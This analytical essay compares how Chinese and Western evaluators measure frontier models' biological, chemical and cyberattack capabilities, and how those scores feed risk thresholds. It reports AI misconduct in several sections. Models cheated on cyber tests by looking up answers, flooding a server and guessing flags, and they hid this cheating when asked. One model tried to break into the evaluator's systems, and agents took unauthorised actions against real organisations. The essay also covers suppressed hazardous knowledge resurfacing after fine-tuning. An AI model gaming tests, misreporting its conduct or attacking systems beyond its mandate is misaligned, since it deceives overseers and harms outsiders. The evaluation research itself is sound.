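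OpenAI's comparison has the opposite imbalance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the company's own model extra training and a web browser to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They did not do the same for the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimate the worst those models could do. Putting the two sets of results side by side would not give a fair comparison of Chinese and American models.

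Elicitation may also explain part of the rise in scores over 2025. On LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, the best models in the lab's July results scored 45.5%, compared with 60% for experts. A few months later, Concordia AI found that two models scored above the experts, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on. Newer models are the obvious reason for the improvement, but Cloning Scenarios has only 33 questions, each worth about three points, so a change of settings that helped with two or three of them would look like substantial progress.

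### Answers that models can guess

The options in multiple-choice tests can also give the answer away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, then gave three models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. The best was about six points below the two human experts, who could read the questions.

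All three models chose the correct option on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. Contamination probably doesn't explain the best score, because that model's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP was public. However, some of the success may come from real knowledge, since a biologist who saw only the options could sometimes rule out those that state something false.

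O'Brien and colleagues also trained a small model, which scored 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the other 868. Its overall score of 53% therefore considerably overstated its knowledge. The effect on the strongest models is much smaller. Even if o4-mini got every guessable question right, its overall score of 87.7% means it must have answered about 82% of the rest correctly. So guessing inflates WMDP scores, mostly those of weak models, but cannot explain why the best models do so well.

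Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 5% of a test's keys were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 95%. In a small test, a few mistakes could change the conclusion. Three wrong keys in ProtocolQA could lower a model's score by 2.8 points, which is more than the gap between DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the experts. A second laboratory that used the same key would repeat the error.

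### Tests without tools or images

Four of the six LAB-Bench question groups that Shanghai AI Lab used are meant for models with tools such as a search engine or software for handling DNA sequences. These four groups contain 1,401 of the 1,542 questions (91%). The lab ran them without tools and warns readers to interpret the results with caution.

| LAB-Bench group | Best model without tools | Human experts |
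|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 (research papers) | 42.7% | 70.0% |
| SuppQA (supplementary files) | 37.8% | 85.0% |
| DbQA (biological databases) | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 62.7% | 79.0% |

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect caution more than ignorance. Qwen-2.5-32b got 1.2% on SuppQA, which is one correct answer out of 82 questions and far worse than random guessing. A model can score that badly if it keeps choosing "Insufficient information", a sensible answer when it cannot open the file the question is about. The lab reported only accuracy, so its results don't show whether the model chose wrong answers or declined to guess.

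How much tools would help depends on the task. On the successor benchmark, LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues found that web search helped a good deal with finding facts in papers, and that tools nearly erased the differences between models on sequence and cloning questions. Database questions stayed among the hardest even with tools. The lab's figures therefore understate what a model with ordinary software can do, by an amount that varies by question group. This mainly affects the lab's estimate of general ability, not its safety scores.

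The tests also lack image questions, even though a person whose experiment is failing may well want to show a model a photograph. Adding the 425 LAB-Bench questions that the lab omitted would only partly fix this, because they concern figures and tables from published papers, and a model could read those perfectly and still misjudge a photograph of dying cells.

### Chemistry

The gaps are wider in chemistry, where the only shared test is WMDP's 408 multiple-choice questions. They test knowledge and don't measure whether a model can work out why a chemical procedure failed. Testers in both countries could miss a model that was very good at this.

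On WMDP's chemistry questions, every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested beat the expert score of 43.3%. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored highest at 79.4%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 came second at 78.9%, but a half-point gap is too small to be meaningful with so few questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of error of more than four points either way for chemistry scores, about twice those for biology. Concordia AI found that models differed little on these questions and that scores rose only slightly over a year.

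Results on the lab's other two chemistry tests were less alarming. The best scores were 47.7% on ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions and 62.9% on predicting whether molecules are toxic. A different model led each test, and neither led on WMDP. Knowledge of dangerous chemistry is evidently not a single ability that any one of these tests can measure.

Western developers' own tests don't necessarily cover what the common tests leave out. OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as a single category of risk and lists five tests in that category for the gpt-oss models. The tests are on the stages of creating a biological threat, virology, laboratory procedures and practical know-how. By their descriptions, none is specifically about chemistry. AISI's private chemistry questions go further by requiring written answers, but only AISI can say what they cover.

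### Training against WMDP

Li and colleagues published WMDP both as a test and as a target for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They wanted other researchers to find ways to lower a model's WMDP score without harming its performance on unrelated benchmarks. A developer who does this lowers the score for every tester. If the knowledge were only hidden, Chinese and Western laboratories would both wrongly conclude that the model knew little.

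A model may retain hazardous knowledge that it doesn't show in tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two methods that suppress such knowledge after a model has been trained. Both worked well at first, but the suppression quickly wore off when the team trained the models further on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Someone adapting such a model for an innocent purpose could therefore bring the knowledge back accidentally.

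The team had more lasting success when it removed the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learned the material. Those models stayed ignorant after further training on ordinary text and resisted most deliberate attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still answer questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A low WMDP score therefore shows at most what a model can recall, and a model with a search engine may not need to recall much. (A person with the same search engine could look up the material too, which limits how much the model adds.)

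This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that a low score is good evidence of safety. The problem seems to be mostly a future one, because none of the lab's 18 models scored low. Even gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI had filtered to remove hazardous biology, scores 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, level with the best models that had no reported filtering. If developers begin to release models with low scores, evaluators could give open-weight ones some harmless further training and test them again. A sharp rise would suggest that the developer had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. For closed models, only the developer can normally run this check.

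Developers can also raise scores by training on the tests. Wallace and colleagues trained their worst-case version of gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, BioLP-Bench and the Cloning Scenarios. They disclosed this, evaluated the model on other tests and did not release it. But their work shows that these three shared resources are convenient training data. A developer who used them to build a better scientific assistant would raise its scores wherever those tests are used, perhaps without making it any more helpful to an attacker.

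### A laboratory trial with novices

All these tests measure the model alone. To find out whether a model helps a person, researchers have to watch people work with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

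The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, their five tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used safe materials. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

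Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA, the Cloning Scenarios and the Virology Capabilities Test, which might have suggested a clear benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

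AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

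The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. LAB-Bench points to the same weakness. Without tools, the lab's models did worse than experts on both sequences and cloning, and Laurent and colleagues found that models still struggle to handle long sequences exactly. So a benchmark can show where a model won't help a novice, even if its scores don't reliably predict how much the model will help overall.

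Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the scores and the results. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, as 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed much.

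The trial is good evidence that high scores can overstate how much a model helps novices, but its main result is only weak evidence that the models gave no help. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be harder or easier with AI, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer, might gain more than novices did. The models date from 2025, so later ones could produce a different result.

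The London analysis that Shanghai AI Lab relied on for its threat model rated the help a novice would get from laboratory troubleshooting as "significant". The trial's estimate for mid-2025 models is closer to modest, though the upper end of its range is consistent with the higher rating. The lab also mentions earlier studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet, even though GPT-4 could answer 60–75% of WMDP's questions.

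### Newer tests and who can use them

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work than WMDP because its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI used an earlier version with 350 questions, some involving images. Every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40%. Because SecureBio had kept the questions private, contamination is a less likely explanation for these scores than it would be for WMDP scores.

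Shanghai AI Lab had no access to the test, but Wallace and colleagues report results for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on it and on three more SecureBio tests. Those three cover human pathogens, molecular biology and advanced biology. Averaged over all four, the worst-case version of gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a web browser. The Chinese model was fairly close to a leading American one on questions that DeepSeek had probably never seen.

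Even so, the Virology Capabilities Test does not measure how much a model helps novices. Hong and colleagues used it to choose the models for their novice trial, and those models still made little difference to how many people finished. A Chinese laboratory with access to the test would learn more about what a model knows of practical virology, but would still have to guess how much of that knowledge a novice could use.

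OpenAI has also built TroubleshootingBench, in which a model must find and fix real errors in procedures written by experts, and answer in its own words. The company's open-weight model did significantly better on it than its Chinese competitors, both before and after the extra training. On most of OpenAI's other biology tests, by contrast, at least one rival open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Because OpenAI built both the test and the winning model, an outside evaluator's results would be more convincing.

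LABBench2 has no such barrier, because its tasks and the software to run them are public. Its ProtocolQA2 group has 125 questions based on longer procedures, some of them previously unpublished. In the cloning tasks, a model has to design the whole experiment, and software then simulates each step to check whether the design would work. Chinese and Western evaluators could both adopt LABBench2 now and would get a better measure of troubleshooting than the original, but they would also share a new set of gaps. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that it still leaves out physical laboratory work, unclear goals and projects that take days or weeks, and that it has only 14 cloning tasks. It also has no chemistry section.

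## What the common cyberattack tests leave out

Cybench is the cyber test that Chinese and Western evaluators most clearly share. It is more practical than the biology quizzes because a model has to break into a system instead of answering questions. When Shanghai AI Lab gave Llama-3.1-8b the 10,000 security questions in CyberMetric, the model scored 83.0%, but it solved none of the Cybench tasks. Qwen-3-8b with its reasoning switched off scored 87.1% on the quiz and also solved none. WMDP's cyber questions, which Concordia AI and xAI both use, are multiple choice too, so a high score on them probably doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack either.

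Cybench leaves out much of what happens in a real attack, and evaluators who run its forty tasks can get very different scores for the same model.

### One set of tasks, several scores

DeepSeek-R1-0528 has Cybench scores from both countries. It solved ten tasks for Shanghai AI Lab and about four more for CAISI.

| Evaluator | Model | Score | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5 |
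| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 7 |
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | GPT-4o (later version) | 17.5% | 7 |
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 9 |
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Concordia AI, third quarter 2025 | Best model | 40.0% | 16 |
| CAISI, December 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 35.5% | 14.2 |
| CAISI, December 2025 | GPT-5 | 73.5% | 29.4 |

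CAISI's figures for these two models aren't whole numbers of tasks, so they are presumably averages over several attempts. The Shanghai lab made only one attempt at each task, and a score from a single run can easily be two or three tasks above or below a model's usual result. Luck may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The lab also stopped each attempt after 30 messages, or about 15 exchanges between the model and the system. On hard tasks, even DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o4-mini ran out of messages. The lab concluded that these tasks were beyond them, which may be true, but a model still working when it was stopped might have succeeded with more messages. For the short hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text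 that models read and write.

Qwen-3-32b solved two tasks with reasoning off and seven with it on, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. The lab also gave models the harder of two task descriptions. For one task, the harder version gives a file and an address, while the easier one adds that the system accepts only certain inputs and that the model should exploit the list of accepted inputs.

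All these choices affect elicitation, and evaluators in different countries will often make them differently. A difference of ten points is worth investigating when the Shanghai lab sets its early-warning line at 40%. But the tasks have the same gaps wherever they are used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker may have to combine several weaknesses. The Shanghai lab uses Cybench to estimate how much a model would help a human attacker with some knowledge of security, but no human takes part in the test.

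Cybench also has fewer tasks left that are hard for models. In 2024, models solved only tasks that had taken the first human team up to 11 minutes. Most of the tasks that models solved in Shanghai were still below that limit, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved one that had taken 42 minutes, and Qwen-3-32b solved one that had taken 132. On the UK AI Security Institute's own apprentice-level tasks, the best models' performance rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of its trends report.

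GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench in CAISI's set-up, leaving only about 11 tasks on which a better model could improve. GPT-5.5 has since scored about 71% on CAISI's harder CTF-Archive-Diamond and would presumably solve nearly all of Cybench. Cybench can still rank weaker models, but it is probably saturated for the leading ones.

### A second test of the same models

Shanghai AI Lab ran its own benchmark, PACEBench, on the same 18 models in July 2025, so the PACEBench results can be compared with those from a shared test. The first version of PACEBench had 15 tasks.

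| Part of PACEBench | Tasks | Share of score | Results in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known flaw on one machine | 9 | 30% | The best models solved several |
| Several machines | 3 | 20% | Some models solved the version with one vulnerable machine, none the other two |
| A chain of attacks | 1 | 20% | No model finished |
| Defended machines | 2 | 30% | A few models beat a badly configured firewall, none a good one |

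The single-machine tasks are not trivial, as the share of human users on a Chinese training platform who had exploited each flaw ranged from 28% to 86%. In the chain, a model has to break into one part of a network and use what it finds there to reach the next. Qwen-3-32b, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-0528 got through the first stage, but none reached the end. The firewalls inspect traffic to a vulnerable website and block anything that looks like an attack.

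The ranking of the strongest models changed considerably from one benchmark to the other.

| Model | Cybench | PACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 41.7% |
| o4-mini | 22.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning off) | 22.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 17.5% | 10.0% |

These figures come from the lab's results tables. The lab's written conclusions list DeepSeek-R1 at 7.5% on Cybench and the older DeepSeek-V3 at 25%, which contradicts both the tables and the lab's point that reasoning models do better.

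DeepSeek-R1-0528 came first on Cybench, by only one task, and sixth on PACEBench. Across all 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting that the lab tested, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. Among the eight combinations that solved at least seven Cybench tasks, it is about 0.3. That figure is rough because the sample is so small, but it suggests that Cybench could identify models with some hacking ability but was much worse at ranking them.

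The size of DeepSeek's deficit is less certain because PACEBench is small. If the two firewall tasks count equally, as the scores suggest, each is worth 15 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the badly configured firewall, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 13.3 points in total, so it can't have done so. That one task accounts for more than half of the gap between the two models. Without it, Claude would still have scored about twice as much as DeepSeek.

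The two tests also differed in their rules and software. On PACEBench, a model had up to five attempts at each task, with up to 150 steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded. These rules favor models that work slowly or succeed only occasionally more than Cybench's single short attempt does. The lab also used different agent software, including professional tools for testing websites, and it considers poor tool use a major bottleneck. If DeepSeek-R1-0528 struggled mainly with the tools, its low score is partly an elicitation error rather than a sign that Cybench overrated it.

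The results are good evidence that a model that leads on Cybench won't necessarily lead on other tests, but they don't show that Cybench's choice of tasks caused the difference. The lab could test this by rerunning Cybench with PACEBench's software, five attempts and 150 steps. If DeepSeek-R1-0528 still did as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tasks would probably explain the difference.

The lab more specifically concludes from the tasks with several machines that including secure machines makes models much less effective. Its control doesn't support this very well. In one task, the model faces four vulnerable machines and two secure ones, and the control removes the secure ones. No model completed either version. Both included a flaw that nearly every model had failed to exploit on a machine by itself, so the secure machines may not have caused the failures.

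Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* has better evidence, because the security company kept the challenges the same and changed only what it told the agents. When the agents knew only the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to look for weaknesses themselves, they no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and often failed to follow up promising leads. Finding the target is evidently a separate skill that Cybench doesn't test. But each success still cost only about $1 to $10, which would hardly deter an attacker.

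### The larger version of February 2026

Shanghai AI Lab's enlarged PACEBench has 17 tasks with a single flaw, seven with several machines, five with chains of attacks and three with defences. The multi-machine and chained-attack tasks now make up 60% of the score, up from 40%. The lab tested ten models, six of which appear below.

| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chains | Defences | Overall |
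|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-max | 35% | 26% | 13.3% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 47% | 16% | 6.7% | 0% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| Grok-4 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score is lower than the 41.7% that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet got in 2025. The newer benchmark has harder tasks and different weights, so the lower score doesn't mean that models became worse at hacking.

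For the defended machines, the lab's text reports that no model beat any of the three firewalls, but the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 beating one each. If the text is right, those three models' overall scores should each be 6.7 points lower, though the order of the ten models would stay the same. Finding out whether these models can get past a properly maintained firewall would require the records of the individual attempts.

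The chain scores are easier to reconcile with the text, where the lab reports that no model completed an attack from beginning to end. A model that finished one of the five chains would score at least 20%, and none scored more than 13.3%. The lab evidently gave credit for early stages.

Grok-4 solved only one task. Such a low score for a leading developer's model may reflect refusals or a set-up problem more than a lack of ability, but the lab does not explain it. The lab also published no Cybench scores for these ten models, so readers cannot use the update to check whether the two benchmarks still rank strong models differently.

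### Answers found online

In at least 0.3% of the Cybench records that Hamin and Edelman searched, a model had succeeded by finding the answer online. Agents also found one Cybench flag in a configuration file where CAISI had accidentally left it. In CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit a known flaw, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the records. In one such task, a model was supposed to use the flaw to crash a server, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. All the models whose Cybench records CAISI searched also tried to guess at least one flag, but none guessed correctly.

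Shanghai AI Lab gave its agents unrestricted internet access. Its published instructions don't forbid them to look up answers, and the lab doesn't mention searching its records for cases where they did. The lab's 2025 scores are probably still sound, because CAISI's search covered five of the models the lab tested, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found no case of one solving a task with an answer from the internet. CAISI didn't report on Qwen-3-32b, so it would be worth checking how that model solved the 132-minute task that stronger models failed.

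Web access made little difference to 2024 models. Yan reports in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve one more Cybench task but lowered GPT-4o's score. o3 and GPT-5, the models CAISI caught using online solutions, were more capable. An evaluator who reuses the lab's settings with current models would therefore have more reason to worry about false alarms.

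In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it analysed had tried to cheat in cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. That rate includes failed attempts, so it can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successful cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. Its staff read the records behind its published results by hand, and as far as they know, no model cheated successfully in any of them.

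Testers can't rely on a model's own account to reveal cheating. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, their answers didn't consistently disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its agents may now install software and visit approved websites during cyber tests, but not browse freely. This makes false alarms about an agent's abilities less likely, but the tests could miss a dangerous ability if the approved list leaves out something a real attacker would use. CAISI had seen agents legitimately use online documentation and a database for factorising large numbers, which helps with some cryptography tasks.

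AISI, by contrast, tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what they can do under permissive conditions. Such tests can harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unusual data transfers that its security team noticed on 28 July 2026 during a routine cyber test. The institute investigated and found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

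Some of this behaviour is itself evidence of danger, but a score based on flags doesn't record it. AISI once misconfigured a test, which made it unsolvable. The model taking the test wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. The model could only have scored zero, but its attempt revealed more about its willingness to attack real systems than a captured flag would have.

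Blocking the internet doesn't help if a model learned the tasks in training. Li's *CyAgent* describes a Stanford project that trained an agent on Cybench by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The project was open about this, but if a developer did the same without saying so, test records might not show it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Attacking The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, is closer to a real attack than solving Cybench's tasks. Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack on this network in one of ten attempts. AISI also tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the network and on 70 of its short hacking tasks. For each of the two, it looked for an American model with similar results.

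| Chinese model | Short hacking tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

The short tasks would have led an evaluator to rate DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.5. But on the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading cyber models even when it was new. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

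Capture-the-flag scores did predict which of the two Chinese models would get further on the network. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4-Pro on CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond and did so again on the network. These short tests were less useful for judging how far each model was behind its American rivals.

In both the Shanghai and AISI results, a DeepSeek model kept up with a Claude model on short tasks and fell behind when the attacks became longer or more realistic. AISI and Shanghai AI Lab used different tests on different models about a year apart, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of PACEBench. But AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance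 from the Chinese models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Short tests can also make Chinese models look too weak. Kimi K3 did poorly on ExploitBench, another narrow test, but succeeded on the network. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the gaps by adjusting every narrow score by the same amount.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, as Kimi K3's result suggests, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. By AISI's estimate, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra runs would achieve little if the model got stuck at the same step every time. But a score from a single attempt, such as the Shanghai lab's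 on Cybench, can't show whether a model that failed a task would occasionally succeed at it.

PACEBench and The Last Ones fill different gaps in Cybench. The Last Ones, AISI's test network, requires a long sequence of steps but has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. PACEBench has firewalls, but they only filter traffic. Neither test includes defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so being unusually good at staying hidden would do little to raise a model's score on either test or on Cybench. Shanghai AI Lab also lacked the time and resources in 2025 to test whether models could write malicious software or trick people into giving them access.

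## Whether safety decisions depend on the public scores

A blind spot in a public benchmark does harm only if someone uses the score to decide what to do with a model. Shanghai AI Lab openly does this, comparing such scores with yellow lines, which are early-warning thresholds, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone and is suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release.

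The lab first converts each result into a safety score, where a lower score means more danger. For a test of ability, the score is the share of tasks the model fails. The yellow line for Cybench is a safety score of 0.6, so a model crosses it by solving more than 40% of the tasks, or at least 17 of the 40.

The table lists the five lines the lab proposed in July 2025 for cyber, biology and chemistry. The last two columns come from applying the lab's formulas to its published results for 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

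| Risk | Tests behind the line | Yellow line | Lowest safety score | Combinations past the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a human hacker | Cybench | 60% | 75.0% | 0 of 21 |
| Attacking without human help | PACEBench | 50% | 58.3% | 0 of 21 |
| Fixing laboratory procedures | BioLP-Bench, ProtocolQA | 41.3% | 45.0% | 0 of 21 |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP, a toxicity test, two refusal tests | 55% | 21.2% | 19 of 21 |
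| Hazardous chemical knowledge | WMDP, two toxicity tests, two refusal tests | 51.3% | 33.1% | 20 of 21 |

The lab based the two cyber lines on its own results and doesn't derive them from any human score. The biology knowledge line is an average of four numbers:

(0.395 + 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.55

The first number is the measured share of WMDP's biology questions that human experts got wrong. The second is the error rate the lab assumed for experts on protein toxicity, and the last two are the lowest refusal rates it would accept. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would score 50% and still cross the line.

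Nearly every model crosses the two knowledge lines, so the lines don't help much in deciding which models to restrict. WMDP is part of the reason. If the lab removed it from both the biology line and the models' scores, the line would rise to 60%, and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning on or off) would move to the safe side. In this case, the shared test makes warnings more common, and any mistakes it causes are more likely to be false alarms than missed dangers.

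A shared blind spot matters more for the three lines that no model crossed. Two of them, for hacking exercises and laboratory procedures, are based entirely on tests that Western developers have also used.

### How o4-mini stayed on the safe side

The line for laboratory procedures comes from the experts' error rates. Experts scored 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and 79.0% on ProtocolQA, so they were wrong 61.6% and 21.0% of the time:

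(61.6% + 21.0%) / 2 = 41.3%

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and 64.8%. Its average error was therefore:

(54.9% + 35.2%) / 2 = 45.0%

This is above 41.3%, so o4-mini did not trigger a warning. It beat the experts on BioLP-Bench by almost 7 points but trailed them on ProtocolQA by 14.

The result depends on averaging the two test scores. If beating the experts on either test were enough for a warning, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 would both have triggered one. Averaging makes sense if the tests are imperfect measures of the same ability, but if they measure different abilities, a weakness in one doesn't reduce the risk from a strength in the other.

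An attacker could also use more than one model. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the best ProtocolQA score, 76.9%. Combining that with o4-mini's BioLP-Bench score gives an average error of 39.0%, which crosses the line, although neither model does so alone. An attacker wouldn't always know which model to trust, so the real benefit of using both would probably be smaller.

Elicitation could also have changed the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average error of 45.8% with reasoning off. Turning on reasoning raised the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores by 2.3 points on BioLP-Bench and 10.2 points on ProtocolQA. The same gains would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average error to 39.5%, enough to cross the line.

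The human baseline matters as much as the models' scores. If the ProtocolQA experts had scored 71% instead of 79%, the line would have been 45.3%, and o4-mini would have crossed it. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, also cites both expert baselines in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are less capable than the leading ones. If those experts were unrepresentative, Chinese and American thresholds could be wrong in the same direction.

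### The laboratory's caveats

Shanghai AI Lab does not treat these passes as proof of safety. It warns that models came close to the line for laboratory procedures in its low-elicitation tests and may have crossed it with better elicitation. On cyber risks, it says it is "not able to rule out" that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines. It therefore advises developers to strengthen safeguards for any model near these lines.

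The lab calls its red lines preliminary. It gives no benchmark score for the cyber red line because it considers current tests too narrow and unrealistic. Cybersecurity professionals would have to help judge whether a model has crossed it.

CAISI's results justify the caution about cyber. In CAISI's set-up, GPT-5 had a Cybench safety score of 26.5%, far past the lab's warning line. Concordia AI's best result, 40% of tasks solved, was on the line but not past it. If Concordia AI also tested GPT-5, the same model would have passed in Concordia AI's set-up and triggered a warning in CAISI's.

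It is unclear whether the lab still applies these lines. Its July 2025 overview assigned a risk zone to most of the tests, but the overview in Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update does not. The lab's web summary of the update, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, doesn't mention yellow lines either. The update covers GPT-5.2, which would almost certainly cross the Cybench line in a set-up like CAISI's, but the lab published no Cybench score for it. On PACEBench, the best model's safety score was 66.5%, which is on the safe side of the old 50% line. But the lab has changed the tasks and their weights since 2025, so the new score can't be compared directly with that line.

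The lab is not a regulator and can only make recommendations, so even a clear warning from it would not stop a release by itself. The lab's scores could probably affect a developer's decisions most directly through the framework that staff of Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote together, which takes its warning thresholds from the lab's framework. It is unclear whether Z.AI has ever held back a model under those thresholds.

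### How xAI moved away from published thresholds

Among Western developers, xAI came close to setting release limits based on shared benchmark scores. In a February 2025 draft policy, it gave example thresholds of 65% on WMDP's biology questions and 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test (xAI, 2025). It planned to choose the final tests and numbers later.

Both example limits were very strict. The best models already scored 35.4% on the virology test, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. All 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested later that year scored above 65% on WMDP's biology questions. Grok could probably have met such limits only by refusing many of the questions, so its scores would have reflected its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

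xAI did not adopt the draft. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review of the policy that replaced it, identifies the loss of these thresholds as the biggest change.

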